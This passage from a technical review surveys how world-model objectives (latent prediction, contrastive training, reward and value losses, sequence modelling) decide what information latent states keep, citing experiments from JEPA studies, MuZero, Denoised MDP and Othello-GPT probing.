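LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines SIGReg with prediction of the next latent state. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) describes it as having about 15 million parameters and training stably without a slow-moving target or stop-gradients. The original tests of LeWorldModel used four environments with plain, stationary backgrounds.

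Contrastive training prevents collapse by making the model pick out the true future from other observations in the batch. If the encoder gave 256 candidates the same latent state, the model could only guess, and its loss would be ln 256, or about 5.5 nats. The latent state must therefore hold enough information to distinguish the candidates, but as with the variance terms and SIGReg, that information can come from any feature that differs between candidates.

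### Influential features and noisy features

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compared deep linear JEPAs with deep linear networks that reconstruct missing parts of the input, in a simplified setting where both learn similar representations. The JEPAs were biased towards "influential" features, meaning those with high regression coefficients.

A regression coefficient measures how much the target changes, on average, for each unit of change in a feature. It equals their covariance divided by the feature's variance. For example, if a flickering wall has a variance of 16 and a covariance of 4 with its next value, its coefficient is 0.25, while a ball with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its next value has a coefficient of 0.9. Adding independent noise to a feature lowers its coefficient because the noise raises the feature's variance but not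 its covariance with the target. This helps explain why latent prediction avoids noisy features, although the analysis covers only linear networks.

Van Assel and colleagues proved in 2025 that latent prediction can have benefits over reconstruction. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) explain in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* that a model that does not reconstruct its input can discard content that is hard to predict or irrelevant to the task.

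Scardecchia and Yang tested this on lists of 102 numbers. Two numbers changed according to known actions, and the other 100 were new random noise at every step. All had roughly equal variance, so encoding a predictable number reduced reconstruction error about as much as encoding a noisy one. A model trained by reconstruction recovered the two predictable numbers only when its latent state was nearly as large as the input.

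A model trained with a contrastive temporal objective recovered the two numbers with about a hundredth of the error of one trained on reconstruction, but its latent states were nearly useless for reconstructing the rest of the input. Training on both objectives, with 100 latent dimensions, gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as training on reconstruction alone and made the next latent state almost 50 times easier to predict. Latent prediction therefore has its clearest advantage when much of the input is unpredictable and the latent state is too small to hold everything.

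### Backgrounds that never change

Irrelevant but perfectly predictable detail causes the opposite problem. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) trained models on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background, then used linear probes to read the dot's position from the latent states. In some videos the background changed with every frame. In others it stayed fixed throughout the video but differed between videos.

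The JEPAs did as well as reconstruction or better when the background kept changing. They failed to represent the dot's position when the background was fixed, even with a million training videos and separate tuning for each noise level. Reconstruction did well in both cases unless the noise was very bright.

The failure follows from the loss. Suppose the encoder copies a few values from the fixed background and ignores the dot:

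- The latent state never changes within a video, so the predictor can copy its input and has zero error.
- The background differs between videos, so every latent number has enough variance.
- The background values are independent of one another, so the covariance penalty is zero.

The VICReg loss is then zero even though the representation contains no information about the dot. Sobal and colleagues show that contrastive training has the same weakness, because a fixed background is enough to identify which video a frame came from. SIGReg does not prevent this either, since background values that follow a bell curve would satisfy its penalty.

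This preference for slow features depends on the interval between predictions. A ball that crosses the screen in two seconds barely moves in a hundredth of a second, so Levy and colleagues argue that a model could keep a feature at one interval and drop it at another.

### Features that predict one another

Earlier theories judged each feature by how well it predicts its own future. Levy and colleagues show that the best choice depends on the whole set of features. The regulariser fixes the entropy of the latent state, so the encoder can lower its prediction error only by making the next latent state less uncertain given the current one. Under their assumptions, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features S that maximises

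I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S))

where Y_t(S) stands for the values of those features at time t. This is the mutual information between the set's present and its future.

Suppose a latent state has room for exactly 2 bits. A traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. Two independent yes-or-no features of the clouds each stay the same 80% of the time. A poster has two yes-or-no features that never change within a video. The possible choices include:

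| Features kept | Information about their own future, in bits |
|---|---|
| Cyclist and one cloud feature | 0.28 |
| Both cloud features | 0.56 |
| Traffic light and cyclist | 1 |
| Both poster features | 2 |

Neither the light nor the cyclist predicts its own future, so a ranking of individual features would put both below the clouds. Together they rank above the clouds because the light predicts the cyclist. The fixed poster still ranks above every other pair, as in Sobal and colleagues' experiment.

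Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, using a model whose latent state held only three numbers. A random "light" determined which photograph would change next. When the light predicted the photographs more reliably, probes could read it more accurately from the latent state, even though its own next value remained unpredictable. In another test, making one pair of photographs more predictable caused the model to represent a separate pair less well. These results support the predicted direction of the effects, but the team did not measure their size in large models trained on natural video.

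Models trained to predict their own representations can discard an unpredictable feature that affects only the reward. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, placed a small patch in the corner of an image and changed it at random. The patch determined which action earned a reward but did not affect later images. Linear probes could read the patch from a reconstruction model with 100% accuracy, but from a JEPA with only 51% (chance was 50%). Increasing the JEPA's latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised its accuracy only to 56%, while training on reward labels for 2% of the steps raised it to 77%.

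### Making a model keep what moves

Karmann and colleagues found a slow-feature bias in LeWorldModel. They trained it on a version of Pong and used powerful probes to measure what its latent states contained. In the table, 0 is a perfect reading and 1 is no better than guessing the average:

| Probe error | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
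| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

In Pong, LeWorldModel with default settings kept the slowly changing score but lost the positions of the ball and bats, even though probes could read those positions from an untrained encoder. Limited capacity did not cause this, because the latent state had 192 numbers and the positions and score took only six. Tuning largely fixed the problem in Pong, but in a golf game the tuned model still lost the ball and the moving obstacles.

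The training loss did not reflect this. In a third game, the model learned to represent a jumping dinosaur and then discarded that representation. A probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps and rose back to 1 by step 20,000, while the loss curve looked normal.

Inverse dynamics, or action prediction, preserved the bats that the player controlled but lost everything else in Pong. It also needs recorded actions.

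MotionJEPA uses the difference between consecutive frames. Subtracting one frame from the other cancels out a fixed background and leaves only what has changed. A second encoder compresses this difference image, and a small network predicts the encoder's output from the two frames' latent states. SIGReg keeps the second encoder from collapsing, so the latent states must contain information about the change. MotionJEPA also applies SIGReg to the latent states, which helps preserve static features.

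Karmann and colleagues then added a wood-grain background to four control tasks, with a different crop in each episode. In 25-step plans, LeWorldModel reached the goal in 20.4% of trials, inverse dynamics in 77.2%, and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. Combining the last two raised the rate to 86.4%. The results show that the bias can harm planning and that training can counter it. However, the difference between MotionJEPA and inverse dynamics was small in these plans. The background also never moved, and a difference image would not cancel out irrelevant motion.

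### Comparisons on moving backgrounds and robot videos

Li compared a contrastive model with Dreamer and with a model that predicts the output of a slowly updated target encoder, training each for a million steps on three simulated control tasks with moving backgrounds. The contrastive model keeps Dreamer's recurrent dynamics and reward prediction, but instead of reconstructing pixels, it uses a latent state and a series of actions to identify patches of the resulting future image among patches from other images.

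With plain backgrounds, all three models eventually performed about equally well. When coloured balls bounced behind the robot, the contrastive model matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks, while the model with the slow-moving target barely improved. With natural video in the background, the contrastive model did substantially better than the other two on every task. It also trained faster than Dreamer because it had no pixel decoder.

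The two models without pixel reconstruction gave very different results, so removing the decoder cannot by itself explain the contrastive model's success. Li used an older version of Dreamer and trained each model three times. None of the tests had backgrounds that stayed fixed within an episode but differed between episodes, the case where Sobal and colleagues found that contrastive training fails.

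Scardecchia and Yang asked whether predictable latent states help even when they contain as much visual detail as those of a reconstruction model. They fine-tuned an image autoencoder on robot videos, with and without an added loss for predicting the next latent state. They stopped each version when it reached the same reconstruction error, froze it, and trained the same kind of video model on its latent states. The errors in the generated videos were:

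| Squared pixel error × 1,000 | Reconstruction only | With latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot set-up | 11.65 | 11.30 |
| New robot set-ups | 33.87 | 29.14 |
| Two sampling steps instead of ten | 15.95 | 12.36 |
| End of the longest rollouts | 33.26 | 30.04 |

Adding a loss for predicting future pixels helped much less. All the autoencoders reconstructed images equally well, so the gains probably came from how the latent space arranged the information rather than from discarding more of it. But the version with latent prediction needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the target reconstruction error.

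To reduce this drawback, Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame as well as the current latent state. The decoder can copy an unchanging table from the earlier frame, so the latent state needs to encode less of it. With this decoder and a moderate weight on latent prediction, the autoencoder matched the standard version's reconstruction error after the same amount of training, and its latent states had about half as much linearly unpredictable variance.

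Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, compared existing encoders. They froze six of them and trained the same kind of video model on each one's latent states, using about 60,000 robot demonstrations. Three encoders came from training on reconstruction. The others were "semantic" encoders, whose training favours the content of an image over its exact pixels. A robot policy then acted inside each video model, and two vision-language models judged whether it completed its tasks. The researchers also used each video model to infer the actions that had led from one real frame to another:

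| Encoder | Type | Policy success | Action error over four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Reconstruction | 17% | 0.61 |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 18% | 0.54 |
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 24% | 0.66 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 34% | 0.42 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 21% | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 33% | 0.52 |

The action errors are stronger evidence than a policy's success inside a video model, because the researchers could check the errors against recorded actions. A policy could succeed often because the model is accurate or because the model makes the task too easy. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of latent prediction. SigLIP 2 learned to match images with text, but Scardecchia and Yang point out that pretrained encoders differ in data, architecture and scale as well as in training objective.

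### Where pixel detail still helps

Nilaksh and colleagues found that a larger video model narrowed the gap in policy success and made the VAE the best encoder on several measures of image and video quality. On FVD, a measure of video error, the larger model scored 3.5 with the VAE and 5.4 with V-JEPA 2.1. It also reproduced depth more accurately with the VAE. The VAE and Cosmos still had larger one-step action errors than all the semantic encoders.

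The video models with reconstruction encoders sometimes changed what an object was, while those with semantic encoders tended to get geometry and contact wrong. For example, with V-JEPA 2.1, a robot opened a drawer less far than it should have. An error of a few centimetres can prevent a robot from reaching into the drawer, even though it may not change what the scene is about.

Pixel detail also matters when another system judges the generated video. Scardecchia and Yang ran three robot policies inside their video models, used a vision-language model to judge success, and compared the results with the policies' success on real robots. With ten sampling steps, the correlation was 0.51 for the standard autoencoder and 0.62 for the one with latent prediction and the modified decoder, a difference within the margin of error. With two steps, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.67. Each figure comes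 from a single training run, but the larger difference suggests that a model can gain from predictable latent states and still produce images detailed enough to judge.

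## Models trained on reward and value

An agent can act well without predicting everything it observes. Its latent state has control sufficiency if the agent can choose actions as well from that state as from its full history. This often takes much less information than predicting observations. Training on reward can let a model discard details that are visible and predictable but irrelevant to the reward, such as a train that passes the window on schedule.

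### Merging states for one reward

Suppose a robot moves between four places:

| Place | Going left leads to | Going right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Red room | Dock | Staircase |
| Blue room | Dock | Staircase |
| Dock | Either room, with equal probability | Either room, with equal probability |
| Staircase | Either room, with equal probability | Either room, with equal probability |

If the robot earns a point for each step it spends at the dock, a model can merge the two rooms without loss. They look different, but neither earns points, and each action has the same result in both. If the robot instead earns a point for each step in the blue room, the model has to keep the rooms separate, but it can merge the dock and the staircase, which earn nothing and lead to the same places.

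Bisimulation is the formal version of this test. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

where r is the expected reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability of moving into C. A bisimulation metric turns the test into a distance:

d(s, t) = max over a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W[P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)] }

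The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. W measures how far apart the two distributions over next states are, using d itself as the distance between states. The distance between the two rooms is 0 for the dock reward and 1 for the blue-room reward.

Exact bisimulation discards everything irrelevant to reward. However, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) point out in *Denoised MDPs* that the bisimulation metric is hard to learn, and that practical versions usually lose this guarantee because they cover only the agent's current policy.

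### Value equivalence

Value equivalence compares whole models instead of states. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Given any estimate v of these values, the Bellman operator computes a new estimate by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

where A is the action the policy takes in s and S′ is the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if both models give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

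A value-equivalent model can be wrong about the world. Suppose γ is 0.5, the robot always goes left, and a model wrongly predicts that the dock always leads to the red room. Under the dock reward, each room is worth 2/3, so the model's update for the dock is 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 4/3, which is correct. Under the blue-room reward, the red room is worth 1/6 and the blue room 7/6. The correct update for the dock is 1/3, but the model gives 0.5 × 1/6 = 1/12.

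As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify. If the rewards are known, each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state. The robot's world has 32 transition probabilities (4 states × 2 actions × 4 next states). Two suitably different policies and four suitably different functions give 32 equations, which only the true probabilities satisfy. Grimm and colleagues prove the general result for finite worlds.

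They also prove that training a small model to predict transitions can waste its capacity. When no model of that size can match every transition, the one that fits them best may give the wrong values, even if another model of the same size gives the right ones.

### How MuZero and TD-MPC2 train their latents

MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict three quantities: the reward, the value and the policy. Its dynamics model outputs a reward along with each new latent state, and a further network reads the value and the policy from that state. Training rolls the model forward through K = 5 real actions and minimises

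loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the current step and the K predicted ones, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The policy target comes from a tree search, which tries out action sequences inside the model. In Atari games, the value target adds the next n discounted rewards to the search's estimate of what follows.

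The value term can make a model retain details that the reward term would not. Suppose the ball in Pong is on a path that will lose the agent a point in 50 steps. This has no effect on the current reward, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 it lowers the current value by 0.99^50 ≈ 0.6.

No term in MuZero's loss compares the latent state with the image or with the true state of the game, so leaving out the brick pattern in Doom would add nothing to the loss. MuZero also has no direct penalty on information in the latent state, so keeping the pattern would add little. The loss alone therefore does not determine whether such details disappear. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on 57 Atari games.

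TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023 for robot control, also trains without a decoder. Its model minimises a weighted sum of three errors at each step of a short rollout:

loss = Σ λ^t [c₁ ‖ẑ_{t+1} − sg(encoder(o_{t+1}))‖² + c₂ × reward error + c₃ × value error]

Here ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted latent state, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weights, and λ gives later steps less weight. The first error is the kind a JEPA minimises, and it provides a training signal even when rewards are rare. The reward and value errors keep task-relevant details in the latent state. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy from the latent state, but the policy's loss does not change the encoder.

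Such training does not always succeed. *HarmonyDream* (2023) reports that TD-MPC, the earlier version, learned no useful policy on some tasks.

### What MuZero's model learned

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the training data. The result does not extend to other policies, but planning is useful only if it can find a better one.

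In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates different policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then ran the same actions in the learned model and in the real environment and compared the total discounted rewards.

For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over the 5 or 10 steps used in training. Across all possible sequences of 4 or 8 actions, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were badly wrong about the policies that the same agents learned later. If a model undervalues an unfamiliar but good strategy, more searching with that model will not reveal it.

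He and colleagues then tested planning without the networks that normally guide it. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model and gave every action equal weight at the start of the search. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the game's true dynamics.

When the learned policy guided the search, planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. The policy favours familiar actions, which the model predicts most accurately, so it partly hides the model's errors.

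These findings are compatible with MuZero's success at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search with MuZero's learned model performed as well as search with a perfect simulator, even with about 100 times the thinking time used in training, but the policy and value networks guided that search. Jinke He and colleagues studied only three deterministic games and the original MuZero loss. They suggest that adding reconstruction or latent prediction to the loss might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

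### Controllable features and relevant features

Wang and colleagues divide the information in a scene by whether the agent can affect it and whether it affects reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

| | Affects the sunlight | Does not affect the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The curtain | A bird that the movement scares away |
| Uncontrollable | The weather | A distant plane |

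Only the curtain matters for the decision. The weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather. Bisimulation would keep the weather because it affects reward, so control sufficiency can require less information than bisimulation.

An uncontrollable feature y is safe to drop if it evolves on its own, has no influence on the rest of the state x, and only adds to the reward:

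reward = r_x(x) + r_y(y)

The agent cannot change the second term, so the actions that maximise the first also maximise the total. A traffic light does not meet this condition, because the reward for driving on depends on the light and the action together.

Wang and colleagues' method, Denoised MDP, learns the split. In the version they used for their main experiments, the latent state has a part x that responds to actions and a part y that evolves without them. Training minimises

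loss = reconstruction error + α(KL_x + β KL_y)

where the reconstruction error covers both images and rewards, and each KL term measures the bits passed through one part of the latent state. Because β is below 1, a detail costs less in y than in x. The model therefore has an incentive to put in x only what it cannot model in y, and the policy uses only x.

One test of Denoised MDP used a simulated robot arm at a desk, with a large television playing videos. A button on the desk shifts the television's picture towards green, and the reward depends on how green the picture is. The lights flicker and the camera shakes. Denoised MDP's x tracked the arm, the button, a desk light and the greenness of the screen, while y held the content of the videos, the flicker and the camera movement. Dreamer captured everything in one latent state. Denoised MDP's policies generally scored best.

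The team also compared the two methods on three control tasks, with these average scores:

| Setting | Denoised MDP | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 849 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 |
| Video background and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 |
| Video background and shaking camera | 254 | 99 |

Denoised MDP helped when there was something to filter out, but not on plain backgrounds. Later comparisons were less favourable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tested robot tasks in realistic scenes, where Denoised MDP scored 155 at lifting a cube and 71 at turning a tap, compared with 167 and 138 for DreamerV3. According to *HarmonyDream* (2023), one possible reason is that Denoised MDP does not increase the weight on predicting reward, so reconstruction can still dominate training.

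Sun and colleagues also object that Denoised MDP tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that affect reward. In principle, Denoised MDP can keep a traffic light in x, because the light's effect on reward is not simply additive. The objection applies more strongly to methods that select features by controllability alone. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains without rewards and plans using only the controllable part of its latent state. The paper acknowledges that this approach cannot capture things that directly interfere with the task, such as something blocking the view.

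Pendharkar measured this weakness in the random-patch experiment by separately varying whether the agent could control the patch and whether the patch was relevant. When the patch determined the best action but the agent could not control it, probes did little better than chance (52%) on a model trained to represent what the agent controls. A model trained on reward kept the patch exactly when it was relevant, whether or not the agent could control it. The bisimulation distance between the patch's two settings was 1, so an ideal representation would separate them. They were 0.105 apart in the JEPA's latent space and about 2 apart in the reconstruction model's.

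Newer designs separate information by both controllability and relevance to reward. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) re-encodes the frozen image codes of a pretrained world model into four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's actions, and only the two relevant groups predict reward. On tasks without distractions, this raised the normalised score by 14% over the pretrained model.

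### Why broad goals require an accurate model

An agent with many goals has less freedom to merge states. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt quantify how accurate a model such an agent must contain. They assume that:

- the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and it observes the state fully;
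- the agent's policy is deterministic and depends on the goal it receives.

A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the red room, then the dock, then the blue room", or a choice between such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth. For every goal up to this depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

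√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate comes from offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent can choose to aim for the door opening at most r times in 100 pulls or more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is low and switches when r reaches about 70, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability.

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101. Increasing the depth a hundredfold, to 10,001, lowers that bound to 0.0075. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could be treating the event as impossible.

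The bound gives no information when n is 1, and a second theorem shows why. When the agent must reach its goal with its next action, even a perfect policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 60%, the agent only needs to pick the first, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 50% and 10%.

Richens and colleagues also extracted models from trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The models' average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The proof needs only n suitable goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to less general agents.

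A robot that only ever seeks the dock does not meet the theorem's assumptions and can still merge the two rooms. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) therefore relates the theorem to the idea that a model's quality depends on which questions it must answer and how far into the future those questions extend. The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in its model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

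A predictive model can also emerge in practice without a prediction loss. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained an agent on reward and limited how often it could observe its real environment. A model inside the agent had to fill in the missing observations, and it learned to do this well enough to help the agent acquire key skills.

### Latents centred on a task

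Recent systems are designed to keep a small latent state that works for several tasks. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TC-WM, which does this without rewards. It uses a linear map to compress the features of a frozen image encoder, DINOv2. Part of the latent state is trained to match the robot's physical state, such as its joint positions and grip. The model also predicts the next latent and physical states and reconstructs the DINOv2 features.

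Fu and colleagues tested TC-WM on nine tasks. It matched the strongest of four other models on simple navigation and was the only one to beat DINO-WM, which predicts the full DINOv2 features, on all three robot-arm tasks. When they added noise to the images in a lifting task, a measure of image similarity fell by 2.5% for TC-WM and 4.8% for DINO-WM. But TC-WM lost visual detail, and other models predicted images better on three of the more visually complex tasks.

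Removing the feature reconstruction term from the loss made the latent state collapse, and planning and image quality both suffered. When the term for the robot's physical state was removed instead, the images stayed about as good but planning succeeded less often. Using physical state as the signal also limits what "task-centred" means here. A lamp that tells the robot which object to pick up need not affect its joints, so only the reconstruction term would encourage the model to retain information about the lamp. The method also needs recordings of the physical state during training.

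*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST-WM, which selects the details to keep for each task. It adds a mask to DreamerV3's latent state, with a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension. Training encourages the mask to keep information that predicts reward and information that identifies the task, and penalises the mask's total size. The policy receives only the masked state. The agent also experiments to collect useful data, for example by lifting cubes of different weights so that the model can learn about mass.

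In a block-stacking task, linear probes recovered the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper almost one-to-one. They did not recover the cubes' size, which never changed, or whether the gripper was open. The data showed whether the gripper was open, and this could plausibly matter for stacking, so a compact latent state may omit information the task needs.

The policy's behavior also depended on its inputs. With only positions, it picked up one cube and placed it on the other. With orientations as well, it used a shortcut, rotating one cube onto the other when they were close together.

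Feng and colleagues then tested transfer to new combinations of skills and objects, and to a task whose object and skill were both new. MIST-WM often scored about 90% as high as an agent that received the true state. Removing the mask hurt transfer more than removing the other parts of the world model's objective, which suggests that discarding irrelevant detail can help with new tasks. On single tasks, MIST-WM beat TD-MPC2 at running and walking but did worse on a difficult reaching task.

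*Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation*, by Zheng, Feng and colleagues, proves that a simple sparsity penalty can separate relevant details from the rest under general conditions. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not establish how much data a real system would need.

MIST-WM keeps training its encoder, its latent state can grow with each new task, and most of the new tasks recombined familiar elements. Its results therefore do not show that a model can transfer without extra training or capacity. In the four-place example, a robot that has merged the two rooms has to retrain its encoder to learn the blue-room reward, while a reconstruction model would probably have kept the colour of the walls. Training on reward is therefore most attractive when the tasks are known in advance or retraining is easy.

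## What sequence models keep of game boards and orbits

Models trained on game transcripts or lists of coordinates learn only to predict what comes next in the sequence, without rewards or images. Researchers know the exact board or law of motion behind each sequence, so they can check what these models retain.

### Reading and editing the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

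*Emergent World Representations* trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The random-play version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a model that never saw games starting with one of the four possible opening moves still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

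Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the best layer of the random-play model and 9.4% in the championship model, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. The researchers then edited the random-play model's activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Editing reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

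Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. Those probes were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Adding one of these probes' directions to the activations changed the model's moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits.

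### Many rules of thumb

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, Othello-GPT often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. This is evidence that it doesn't always work out the board before choosing a move. They suggest that when most squares are full, a simpler calculation may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably uses both methods.

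*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the model computes the board state itself from many local rules. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Some neurons detect lines of discs that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond to the move number, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early in the game.

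In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree that reaches its prediction after at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

The team then switched off the neurons that detect a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the corresponding move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but the model can usually find the move without them.

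A collection of local rules can still produce a world model, since the rules may be how the network computes the board. Readers of the 2024 report pointed out that eight layers are too few for a transformer to update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves. They added that an ordinary legal-move checker would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran in parallel. The important question is whether the rules remain correct in unusual positions.

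Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and played against them with a program that always moved legally but chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 models could be led into an illegal move. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the program succeeded in 97% of games. When that model chose the moves for both sides, with a referee correcting White's illegal ones, Black made an illegal move in only 17% of games.

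Another attack chose moves that maximised the errors of a board probe. If the model relied on the board the probe decoded, this should have caused many illegal moves. The model made an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% when the attack chose random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their models. But they probed only the last layer, which may have lost information that earlier layers use. The Othello edits also changed earlier layers.

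### The inductive bias probe

Legal moves and decoded boards both come from the task a model was trained on. The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues introduced, tests what a model assumes when it learns something new. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it ends in.
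3. Use the copy to label other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

The probe produces two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 of a five-position strip. "Right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both lead to position 2, so a model that learns in terms of position should always give them the same label. A sequence that leads to position 4 should match that label only by chance, about half the time. A perfect model would therefore have a raw distinguishing score of only about 0.5, so the researchers rescale the results to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on respecting state without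 distinguishing any positions.

When states are continuous, the probe compares the model with an "oracle" that learns the same tasks directly from the true state. When the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the model should too.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied this test to planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets, using 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted no movement.

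In Newtonian mechanics, the next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples of the predictions:

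| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

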